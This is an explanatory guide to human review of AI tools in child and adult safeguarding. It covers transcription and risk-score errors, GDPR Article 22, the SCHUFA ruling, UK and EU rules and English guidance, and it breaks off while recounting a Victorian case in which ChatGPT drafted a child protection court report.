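# Human review of AI decisions involving sensitive personal and safeguarding data

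## What is human review of AI in safeguarding?

Safeguarding means protecting children and adults at risk from abuse, neglect and exploitation. In England, local councils share responsibility for safeguarding children with the police and the health service. Council social workers support around 400,000 children on any one day, according to the government's *Children's Social Care National Framework*. AI tools now do part of this work. In human review, also called human-in-the-loop review, a person examines what such a tool produces and can change or reject it before it takes effect.

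Most of the tools were introduced to help with paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers by their professional association. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or doing paperwork and only 11 face to face with children and families. Software that writes up visits therefore looks attractive, but someone has to check each write-up, and careful checking uses up some of the time the software saves.

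### Text, scores and alerts

What a reviewer has to check depends on what the tool produces.

Some AI tools produce text. For example, a transcription tool records and transcribes a conversation, then uses a language model (a program that generates text from patterns learned from very large amounts of text) to summarise it or fill in a form. The reviewer compares the result with what people said, looking for hallucinations (statements the source does not support) and omissions (relevant facts in the source that the output leaves out). Omissions are usually harder to find because the reviewer has to remember what is missing. The reviewer also needs to check who said what and whether the summary presents a suspicion as fact. Often only the social worker who was in the room can make these checks from memory.

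Other tools produce a risk score, a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely a later harm or intervention is in a case. The reviewer has no recording to compare the score with. A score of 17 out of 20 describes how often things went badly in past cases with similar data, so one child's outcome can't prove it right or wrong. The reviewer can ask exactly what the score predicts (an injury or a removal into care, for example), whether the data are correct and current, and what she knows about this family that the model had no data on. Scores can also combine machine and human observations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) describes a pain assessment tool for people who may be unable to say they are in pain. Software analyses the person's face, a caregiver records movement and sounds, and the tool calculates an overall score. A reviewer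 of that score has to check the caregiver's observations too.

Monitoring tools alert staff to possible harm, such as the sound of a fall in a care home or a pupil's search for ways to self-harm on a school computer. The reviewer has to establish whether the event happened, who was involved and how fast someone must act. Periods without alerts also need checking, because the system can miss events. The Department of Health and Social Care notes that acoustic monitoring reduces the need for staff to look in on residents at night, which spares people's sleep. But with fewer visits, staff may not be coming by to find a resident whose fall the system missed.

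Text tools are by far the best documented of these in English children's services. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, surveyed the 151 eligible authorities in November and December 2025, and 110 replied. Its report, *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), found that 79% of respondents reported using AI in children's services, while 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services. Even if none of the 41 authorities that did not reply used AI, the 87 that reported using it would make up 58% of all eligible authorities.

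The 79% includes councils where staff have nothing more specialised than Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that comes with office software. 95% of the AI-using councils had it. A better sign of deliberate investment is that 53% of them used Magic Notes, a transcription and drafting product for social work that councils must buy separately. The 4% understates governance, since another 38% had a strategy for the whole council and 74% had guidance for staff. The products that respondents named were nearly all text tools, so the survey provides little information about scores or alerts. The association published no figure on who checks the output or how.

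An earlier survey, reported in the County Councils Network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology*, found that 85% of responding county and unitary councils used AI. Of those, 54% used it in children's services, which is a little under half of all respondents. The survey covered 37 councils in early 2025, according to UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI*. The earlier and later surveys covered different sets of councils, so the difference between their results suggests growth but doesn't measure it.

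### One report, from the first call to closure

Maya is an invented seven-year-old. On a Monday morning her teacher phones the council. Maya has a bruise on her upper arm, she keeps falling asleep in class, and she has told the teacher that she doesn't like it when Dan, her mother's boyfriend, stays the night. The teacher adds that Maya fell over at football on Friday.

**Screening.** An AI transcription tool can turn the call into a written summary within minutes. A search tool can pull up the family's earlier contacts with the council and, if the council has a risk model, software can attach a risk score. A person then has to screen the report, which means deciding whether anyone will investigate it. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026) gives that decision to a supervisor or manager with a social work qualification, who has one working day to make it. The Department for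 Education's *Working together to safeguard children* page says organisations must follow this guidance unless they have a good reason not to. The supervisor decides whether Maya needs protection at once, whether she needs an assessment as a "child in need" of services, or whether there is reasonable cause to suspect that she is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm. If the summary leaves out the football, the supervisor reads about an unexplained bruise and a child's dislike of a man in the house.

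**Investigation.** The supervisor suspects harm, so the council holds a strategy discussion with at least a social worker, health practitioners and the police. A tool can take the minutes and list the actions. Based on that discussion, the council decides whether to open a section 47 enquiry, named after the section of the Children Act 1989 that requires it. A social worker leads the enquiry, sees Maya alone, interviews the adults and gathers the family's history. A transcription tool can record those conversations, but not that Maya goes quiet when the front door opens, unless the social worker says so aloud or types it in afterwards.

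**Assessment.** The findings go into an assessment, which should take no more than 45 working days from the referral. It covers Maya's development, the adults' capacity to meet her needs, and the wider family and surroundings. A language model can sort weeks of transcripts under those headings and also draft the analysis. Drafting the analysis begins to overlap with making the decision, because a social worker has to weigh the evidence to write an analysis but may only correct one that is already written.

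Deciding whether Maya is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm is a threshold decision, a judgement about whether a case is serious enough for a given legal or protective step. The social worker makes the decision and a supervisor reviews it. Child protection had this kind of human review long before it had AI, but the supervisor relies heavily on the social worker's written account. If AI writes a wrong sentence and the social worker doesn't correct it, the sentence reaches the supervisor under the social worker's name, and the supervisor has little reason to suspect that a machine wrote it.

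If the concerns are confirmed, the council calls a child protection conference within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. An AI tool can draft the conference report. With the family present, the practitioners at the conference decide whether Maya is at risk of significant harm and agree an outline protection plan.

**Court report.** If the plan fails and Maya remains at risk, the council decides whether the case meets, in principle, the threshold for care proceedings, in which a court can place a child in the council's care. A tool can build a chronology from two years of notes and draft the social worker's statement. The social worker is responsible for the statement, and a judge decides the case. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* allows councils to use records of key discussions with the family as evidence of how they made decisions, so a note that someone only skimmed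 can become evidence in court.

**Closure.** The practitioners review Maya's plan within three months and then at least every six months. If the plan works, they end it when they judge that she is no longer suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. A tool can draft the closing summary and list the actions that the adults have completed. But Maya's mother may have attended every parenting session without anything changing at home, so a person who knows the family has to judge whether things there have changed.

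Parts of this path are changing. The Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection* describes new multi-agency child protection teams in every area under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, and an information-sharing duty scheduled to start in September 2026.

### Approval, supervision and full automation

In Maya's case, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. The note remains a draft until the social worker approves it. The Department of Health and Social Care expects the same in adult care, where a member of staff must review any AI-assisted care plan for accuracy.

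Supervision of a running system is looser. The system acts on its own while a person watches it and can step in, change its settings or switch it off. For example, night sensors in a care home send alerts to a caregiver's phone without anyone approving them first, but staff can respond to an alert, dismiss it or move a badly placed sensor.

Under full automation, the output takes effect with no person involved. Much of this is harmless. For example, sensors can switch on the lights for a resident who gets up at night, and requiring a person to approve this each time would protect no one. In the Local Government Association survey, 16% of councils used robotic process automation in their case management systems. This software follows fixed rules to do jobs such as data entry.

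One system can combine these arrangements in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a council's supervisors might read every referral that scores above 10, while software closes the rest with a standard letter. The council could truthfully report that a person reviews every high-risk case, even though software alone decides what happens to every other child, including any whom the model scored too low. The legal test of meaningful human involvement is whether a person took a real part in the decision, however the council describes its process.

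### False alarms and missed children

A false positive is a warning of harm where there is none. A false negative is a real harm that the tool fails to flag. The terms come from statistics and apply most neatly to scores and alerts, but faults in text can have the same effects. The missing football match pushes Maya's case towards a false positive, while a hallucinated line that she "feels safe at home" would push it towards a false negative.

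Adjusting a model's cut-off to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 referrals concern a child in serious danger, and that a model flags 80% of those children and 10% of the other 950. It flags 40 children who are in danger and 95 who are not, so about seven in ten flags are false, and it misses 10 children in danger. If the council lowers the cut-off, it will probably find some of those 10, but it will also investigate many more families who have done nothing wrong. Raising the cut-off spares those families but misses more children in danger.

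Neither error is safe to prefer. A child whom the system misses may go on living with the person who is hurting her. When a family is wrongly suspected, a social worker questions the child alone, police and doctors share what they know about the parents, and the suspicion stays on file. At worst, a court separates a child from parents who did her no harm. Investigating whenever there is doubt therefore harms some families. Missed children are also harder to discover than false alarms, because an investigation that finds nothing at least suggests a false alarm, while a council may learn of a missed child only after a serious injury, or never.

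Reviewers are there to catch both, but they can err in opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, despite evidence that it is wrong. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* already warns practitioners about their own wish to think the best of adults, and a low score makes that wish easier to indulge. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a tool after seeing it err, even where it would do better than a person. For example, a supervisor who remembers one child who ended up in hospital after a low score may never trust the model again.

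This makes overrides, where a reviewer departs from the system's recommendation, hard to interpret. If supervisors override 2% of recommendations, the model may be very good or the supervisors may have stopped examining them. We can only distinguish the two by finding out what later happened to the children, and no one will have checked this for many of those whose cases the council closed.

### Whose information is in the record

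A case record is the official file of notes, assessments and decisions about a person or family. Much of Maya's record concerns other people because, under the guidance, an assessment should explore the needs of every family member and how those needs affect one another. The record includes her mother's treatment for depression, her older brother's autism diagnosis, Dan's old conviction for assault, the name of the teacher who called, and the address her mother moved to two years ago to get away from Maya's father.

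Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives its strictest protection to special category data, which covers health, racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. The depression and the autism are special category data. Separate rules on criminal records cover Dan's conviction. The mother's address is legally ordinary personal data, though it may be the most dangerous detail in the file. In the wider sense that matters for safeguarding, sensitive personal data means any information whose misuse could seriously harm someone, including that address.

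A reviewer therefore has to check whether an AI draft is safe to share as well as whether it is accurate. Before a conference, the social worker shares information with the family where appropriate, and Maya's father may be among those who receive it. A summary that correctly states where Maya's mother lives could help him find her.

Families could catch some of the mistakes if they saw the records in time. In the Local Government Association survey, 5% of councils had technology that let parents or carers view their children's records, and 4% had technology that let children view their own.

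## When do law and official guidance require a person to decide?

A person has to screen Maya's referral, whatever software her council owns, because *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* gives that decision to a qualified supervisor or manager. Many other safeguarding decisions have no rule naming who must make them. For these, the main protection in Europe is data protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The EU has added rules on how people must oversee certain AI systems, and the UK government published guidance on AI in English social care in November 2026. Hardly any of this law and guidance forbids AI from contributing to a decision, and the main difficulty is working out how much the person has to contribute.

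### Article 22 of the EU GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so an organisation has to obey it even if nobody objects.

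The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Until the court ruled in 2023, it was unclear whether an earlier step, such as calculating the score behind the refusal, could also count as a decision.

In guidelines they revised in February 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having a clerk approve every result. If someone routinely applies a machine's output without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly told organisations that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely"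 apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as withdrawing a benefit does. Opening a section 47 enquiry into possible significant harm to a child doesn't change anyone's rights by itself, but it intrudes so far into a family's life that its effect very likely counts as similarly significant. If the child is in danger, a decision not to investigate can affect her even more.

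Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Child protection offices don't have contracts with the families they investigate, and a parent who is afraid of losing a child can't freely refuse consent. So in practice, an office would need a law authorising it to let software make such decisions.

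The rule is stricter for special category data. Even when an exception applies, an organisation can't base the decision on such data without explicit consent or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. Maya's file records her mother's depression and her brother's autism, so a decision that used the whole file would have to satisfy this rule. According to the preamble, solely automated decisions of this kind should also not concern a child. In their guidelines, regulators don't treat this as an absolute ban, because Article 22 doesn't include it, but they advise organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions for children.

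### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman a loan on the basis of her score, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

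In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. It relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case that banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a poor score, and concluded that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

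The court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules for automated decisions, and the bank generally wouldn't know enough about the scoring to explain it. The court also saw a risk that organisations could get around Article 22 by splitting a decision into a score and a later approval.

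The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to a child-protection risk score. Suppose a company scores referrals for a child welfare office in an EU country, and the office investigates nearly every family that scores above 15 out of 20. The company's calculation would probably be the automated decision, even if a social worker signs the order for each investigation. It would then fall under Article 22, so the office and the company would need a law that authorises it and includes safeguards. If the model used health data, the stricter rule would apply.

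If the office runs its own model, the comparison with SCHUFA is weaker. The same organisation holds the model and makes the final decision, so it can explain both, and the gap in protection that concerned the court doesn't arise. But the office could still evade Article 22 by adding a nominal approval, which was the court's other concern. I expect that concern to matter more here, because the family has even less choice about dealing with a child welfare office than a borrower has about dealing with a bank.

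The court accepted that an organisation "draws strongly" on a score if it follows the score in "almost all cases", but did not set a minimum. An office that investigates 60% of high-scoring families therefore can't tell from the ruling whether it "draws strongly" on the score.

### What the UK changed

After leaving the EU, the UK kept a nearly identical Article 22, whose text Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before then. It describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

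Under **Article 22A**, a decision is solely automated when people had "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Giving a child a risk score is profiling, so a council must consider the score's influence when it assesses its own process. A significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect.

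**Article 22B** keeps a restriction for special category data. Software alone can't make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the data processing behind it or two other conditions are both met. The decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must be a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The general ban no longer applies to other data, so a council could let software refuse a hardship payment based on income and rent alone, as long as it provided the safeguards. If the software also used a parent's diagnosis, the stricter rule would apply.

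Article 22B also bars an organisation from letting software alone make a significant decision if it relies on a "recognised legitimate interest" to use the personal data. The 2025 Act lists these interests, which are purposes for which an organisation may use personal data without weighing its interests against the person's. Safeguarding vulnerable people is one of them. The restriction matters to charities and private care providers, but it has little effect on councils' own casework because public authorities can't rely on recognised legitimate interests for their official tasks.

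**Article 22C** applies only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A council that declares its reviewers' involvement meaningful therefore avoids these safeguards and the restriction in Article 22B. This gives the council an incentive to judge its own review process favourably, although families keep other rights, such as the right to see their data. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

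Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and as a similarly significant effect. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for such regulations and reassess their systems if any are made.

Police, who take part in strategy discussions about children such as Maya, follow parallel rules when they handle data for law enforcement. These rules are in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018, and they treat a decision as significant only if its effect on the person is *adverse*. The general rule that covers councils does not include that word.

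The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Under the draft, an organisation has to establish that its system makes a decision about a person, that the decision is significant and that no person was meaningfully involved. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* notes that the ICO proposes a broad definition of "decision" that covers a conclusion or outcome. This could include a score or a system's conclusion that a referral needs no action. The draft doesn't bind the courts, though they may find it persuasive.

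SCHUFA doesn't bind UK courts either, because the ruling came after the UK had left the EU's legal system, but they may take it into account. The circumvention argument is as strong in the UK as in Germany, but the UK statute focuses on what the person did. A UK court might therefore decide the same case by asking whether the bank's employee was meaningfully involved, without treating the score as a separate decision.

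### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals. The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, and most of its duties concern those it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. If a risk model displays only "17", without explaining what the number predicts or letting the overseer record disagreement, the developer would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

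Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need. A newly qualified worker who has to ask two managers before departing from a score has little authority, even if she has had the training. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

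Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The AI Act makes it easier for a person to intervene, and the GDPR restricts what can happen without human intervention. A system could lawfully act by itself while a competent person monitored it, provided Article 22 of the GDPR didn't forbid the resulting decisions.

It is uncertain whether child-protection tools are high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses but does not name child protection. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A model that decides which families receive home help would probably fall under this entry. A model that decides which families to investigate fits it poorly, because an investigation is imposed on a family. Arguably the entry still applies,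 because families often come to receive support through an investigation, so the score affects their access to a service. I think the narrower reading, which excludes investigations, fits the wording better, but a developer that sells one score for both purposes should expect the whole product to be high-risk.

Another entry covers systems used by or for law enforcement authorities to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A model that police used to predict which children will suffer abuse would be on the list. The same model in a child welfare office might not be, although its mistakes would hurt the same children. The list also includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. That entry doesn't cover a tool that helps a social worker draft her court statement, because she isn't a judge or acting for one.

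Even a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Providers of most note-taking tools could argue that their tools qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it can't apply to risk scores.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. They don't bind an English council that uses a system only in England, though a company that sells the same product in Ireland will have to comply there.

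### Guidance for social care in England

On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, which sets out their joint position on AI in children's and adults' social care. It consists of a main document, *AI in social care*, and *Using AI in social care: a quick guide for practitioners*. It is mainly for local authorities, but the departments say the principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. They call it a foundation and expect to add to it.

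The guidance is non-statutory, so it doesn't bind councils as *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* does. It also can't relax any existing duty. If a manager let software screen Maya's referral, the council could not use the government's support for AI as a defence.

The announcement *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists several uses of AI: transcribing and summarising case notes, translating information, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. Identifying gaps goes well beyond transcription, because the tool has to compare what a family receives with what it seems to need. A practitioner who receives the resulting list may not look for needs that aren't on it.

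According to the same announcement, the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and is meant to be a single national reference point. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, described it as "keeping practitioners and their professional judgement central". She also said organisations must take responsibility for governing AI, introducing it and supporting its use. That responsibility is an important addition to professional judgement because a social worker can correct a draft but can't choose the supplier, test the product on regional accents or give herself another half-hour to check.

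The departments support their case with a pilot in Swindon's adult social care, where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63%. Writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of 4. The conversation with the person also fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, which the departments also count as a saving. Social workers may well talk more efficiently when they don't have to type, but some people take an hour to mention that a relative is hitting them or taking their money. The announcement gives no figures on what the shorter conversations missed or how many mistakes the drafts contained.

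Guidance for particular services gives more detailed instructions on checking. In September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care told adult care providers that staff must review AI-assisted care plans, and acknowledged that there was little evidence that generative AI could produce truly personalised ones. A reviewer therefore has to check that the plan suits the particular resident, since every statement in a plan can be true and still apply to almost anyone. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a procedure added in May 2026, tells staff that AI should not replace professional judgement and that decisions should always involve human oversight.

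Government-backed guidance for schools is more specific about which tasks to leave to people. Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans* reports that staff may use AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs, but should not let it decide whether a pupil has such a need or use it to provide social, emotional or mental health support. The article's opening says schools shouldn't let AI write statutory documents, such as the plans that set out a child's legal entitlement to support. It later says they shouldn't do so "without a significant professional review", which leaves room for AI to write the first draft.

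The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* similarly says that people remain responsible for decisions across public services, and that services should ensure meaningful human review where AI could affect individuals. The privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria went further than any of this guidance by ordering the child protection department to block its staff from using generative AI tools.

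### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. To receive certain federal child protection grants, states must have procedures for promptly screening and investigating reports of abuse, but the grant law doesn't require a person to make the screening decision without relying on a score. A judge becomes involved when the state takes a child away, because the Constitution gives parents a right to a hearing at that point, but they have no similar right when the state decides whether to send a caseworker to their home.

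In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use "high-impact" AI. The memorandum doesn't cover the state and county agencies that run child protection. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess whether they might lead to discrimination. California's consumer privacy regulations contain something close to a test of meaningful human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Those rules apply to businesses from 2027, so they won't cover a county that investigates families.

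The agencies' own policies therefore matter a great deal. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, decided that the highest risk scores should lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. A neighbouring county could adopt a different policy, or none. Human review also matters in criminal cases involving online abuse, because some federal courts require police to get a warrant before opening a flagged file that nobody at the platform has viewed.

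### Three tools in Maya's case

**A drafted summary.** The council's software turns the teacher's phone call into a half-page note, which the supervisor reads before deciding what to do. The software hasn't made a significant decision, so Article 22 and its UK replacements don't apply to the note. If the AI Act's list covered the tool at all, the tool would probably count as preparing material for a person. The council must still check the note, because data protection law requires it to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and because the supervisor can't decide properly if the note leaves out the football match.

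This changes if the note ends with "low concern, no further action suggested". The software has then evaluated Maya's situation, and a supervisor with 40 notes to read before lunch may accept the suggestion without opening the referral. Under the ICO's broad reading, that suggestion could be a decision, and what the supervisor does next determines whether it is solely automated.

The software gives Maya a score of 17 out of 20, and the council's policy says that supervisors may disregard scores. The policy alone doesn't establish meaningful human involvement. The council needs to know how scores affect what supervisors do.

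Suppose two councils each have 90 referrals with a high score, and supervisors in each investigate 88 of them. In both councils, the supervisors recorded a provisional decision before they saw each score. In the first, they had already chosen to investigate 86 of the 90, so the scores may have changed only two decisions. In the second, they had chosen only 50, so the scores may have changed 38. The second council relies much more on its model, although the identical agreement rates would suggest rubber-stamping in both.

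A supervisor's review can still be meaningful if she changes her mind after seeing a score. She might go back to the file and find an earlier injury she had overlooked, and she should then be able to give the injury as her reason. If her only reason is the score of 17, she has let the model decide, and a council whose model uses health data would need to satisfy Article 22B.

**A score that triggers an investigation.** The council now changes its policy so that any score above 15 automatically opens a section 47 enquiry unless a supervisor cancels it within two hours. On Monday the supervisor is in a meeting, and Maya's enquiry opens without review. The supervisor could have stopped it, but no one took part in the decision. Because the decision significantly affects the family and the score used health data, Article 22B forbids it unless a condition in that article applies. The council would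 have to argue that the Children Act 1989 authorises the decision. The Act requires an enquiry when a council has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, but it is doubtful that a score calculated from other children's cases gives reasonable cause when no one has compared it with the facts of Maya's case. The policy also conflicts with *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* because no qualified person screened the referral. In an EU country, SCHUFA would lead to much the same result.

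The council might reply that the score only starts an investigation and that people make every decision after that. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model to select benefit claims for review and similarly says that its staff will always decide what happens to those claims. But research by the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error, so most reviews put people through the process without finding an error. An unnecessary section 47 enquiry is far more intrusive than a request for bank statements, and a later finding that Maya is safe doesn't undo that intrusion.

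The council could keep the score and still comply by using it to move urgent referrals to the top of the supervisor's list. She would then read Maya's referral sooner, and the enquiry would open only if she decided to open it.

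## What do language models get wrong in case records?

When the supervisor reads the note of the teacher's call about Maya, she relies on every step that turned the call into text. The tool transcribes the call, labels the speakers, summarises what they said, fits the summary to a form and often rewrites it in an official tone. A social worker then files the result. Each step can add its own kind of error, and a later step can make an earlier error harder to spot.

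Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, collected examples of such errors for *Scribe and prejudice?*, their February 2026 report. They carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with people's legal rights to care. Most of the interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The others were managers who buy or evaluate them and experts from industry and universities, Oliver Bruff of the institute said in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar for people who work in children's care.

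### From speech to a filed document

Transcription software estimates which words most probably produced the sounds in a recording. If someone mumbles or a door slams, the transcript may contain a plausible wrong word where a careful typist would have left a gap. Missing one weak syllable can turn "He didn't hurt me" into "He did hurt me", and both make sense in a child protection interview.

Bruff said that the large models behind current tools had made transcription much more accurate. He also cited academic evidence that the tools can do worse with some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't English. Interviewees had seen mistakes with accents and dialects. A tool that performs well across a council can therefore perform badly for a family who may already find it hard to make professionals understand them.

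Some social workers don't record conversations but dictate or type notes into the tool afterwards, so it works only from what they remembered to mention. If a parent later disputes what a child said, there is no recording to check.

Next, the software groups stretches of speech that sound like the same voice and labels each group as one speaker. Similar voices, very short answers and people talking over each other make this harder. Suppose Maya and her mother are in the room and Maya says, "I don't like it when he shouts." If the software attributes the sentence to her mother, the record no longer shows that a child said this about her own home. A reviewer who checks only the wording won't notice the error, because every word is correct.

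A language model then summarises the transcript by generating likely text, which is usually true. But Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker told the institute a tool had recorded suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) when the client had "at no point" talked about it. The worker removed the sentence before it entered the case record. The error may have happened because assessments of people in distress often discuss suicide, which makes a sentence about it likely even when it isn't true of the client. If the client were a parent and the sentence had stayed in, a later reader might have treated it as evidence about a child's safety.

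Summaries can also leave out the most important part of a conversation. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or someone's pets, when the social worker wanted it to describe the parents' intense arguments and how much they distressed the child. Conversations with children are often mostly about pets and school, because social workers use these subjects to put a child at ease. Even a summary that accurately reflected the time spent on each subject would therefore be a poor record of the risk.

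The tool may then have to fit its summary to a form. Suppose the form has a box for alcohol and drugs, and nobody mentioned either. The accurate entry is "not discussed", but the model may write "no concerns about alcohol", which a reader would take to mean that someone asked and got a reassuring answer. A true fact can also mislead because of the heading it appears under. For example, a note that a child has toys in their bedroom is an ordinary observation, but under "family strengths" it counts in the parents' favour.

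Rewriting for tone can lower or raise the apparent risk without adding facts. "Dan grabbed her by the arm" could become "there was a physical altercation", which leaves out who did what to whom. In the other direction, "Mum says she's been feeling down" could become "mother presents with depressive symptoms", which sounds like a clinician's opinion. Several interviewees found their tools' drafts too formal and academic. One said the way her tool referred to children was "horrific" and that she spent a lot of time correcting it. This also matters to families, because they can't easily challenge a record they struggle to understand.

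Finally, the social worker copies the text into the case system, where other people will use it to write later documents. One interviewee had already seen wrong names and a passage about someone's cat on a child's file, because a colleague hadn't proofread properly. A more plausible error can do more harm because it can spread to other documents. If Maya's assessment, her conference report and the court chronology all draw on the same faulty note, the error will appear in all three, and a judge might mistake them for separate pieces of evidence that agree.

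### Why fluent text hides errors

A social worker's rushed notes often show where they are weak through gaps, half-sentences and question marks in the margin. A language model usually writes complete, grammatical sentences whether or not the transcript supports them, so a reviewer can't tell from the writing which ones to doubt.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of his council's tool as a Dictaphone and a typist. That description fits transcription, which a reviewer can check word for word against the recording, better than it fits summarising. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes an article which argues that similar tools in medicine select, filter and reformulate what people say. The article likens such a tool to another clinician in the room, with assumptions of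 its own, rather than to a stenographer. A reviewer who expects typing errors may therefore correct a misspelt name but not ask why the summary gives one sentence to the arguments and four to school.

Some faults don't show in a single record, even to a careful reader. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot than plainly false content (*Scribe and prejudice?*, a 2026 article about the study). A reviewer reading one woman's record can't see how the tool would have described a man with the same needs.

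For now, readers can sometimes recognise machine-written text by its odd style. Morgan said that front-line managers in his council check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. Making a record more personal probably improves it, but editing out the AI style could remove a warning sign without correcting a false statement.

### The doll in a Victorian court report

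In the Australian state of Victoria, odd wording revealed that a child protection worker had used AI to draft a report, but only after the report had reached a court. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published a full account in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

The case involved a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing had decided that the child was at unacceptable risk, and the Children's Court had made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. Around September 2023, a child protection worker prepared a protection application report, which helps the court decide whether a child needs protection and what order to make. In it, the worker assesses the risks to the child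 and the parents' ability to keep the child safe.

The worker used ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, to help draft the report. One part of the report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part listed the same doll as a notable strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". Someone who read only the later part would have thought better of the parents. The department also objected to the phrase "alleged misconduct", which minimised sexually violent behaviour, and to a statement that the adults had shown care and support in their parenting.

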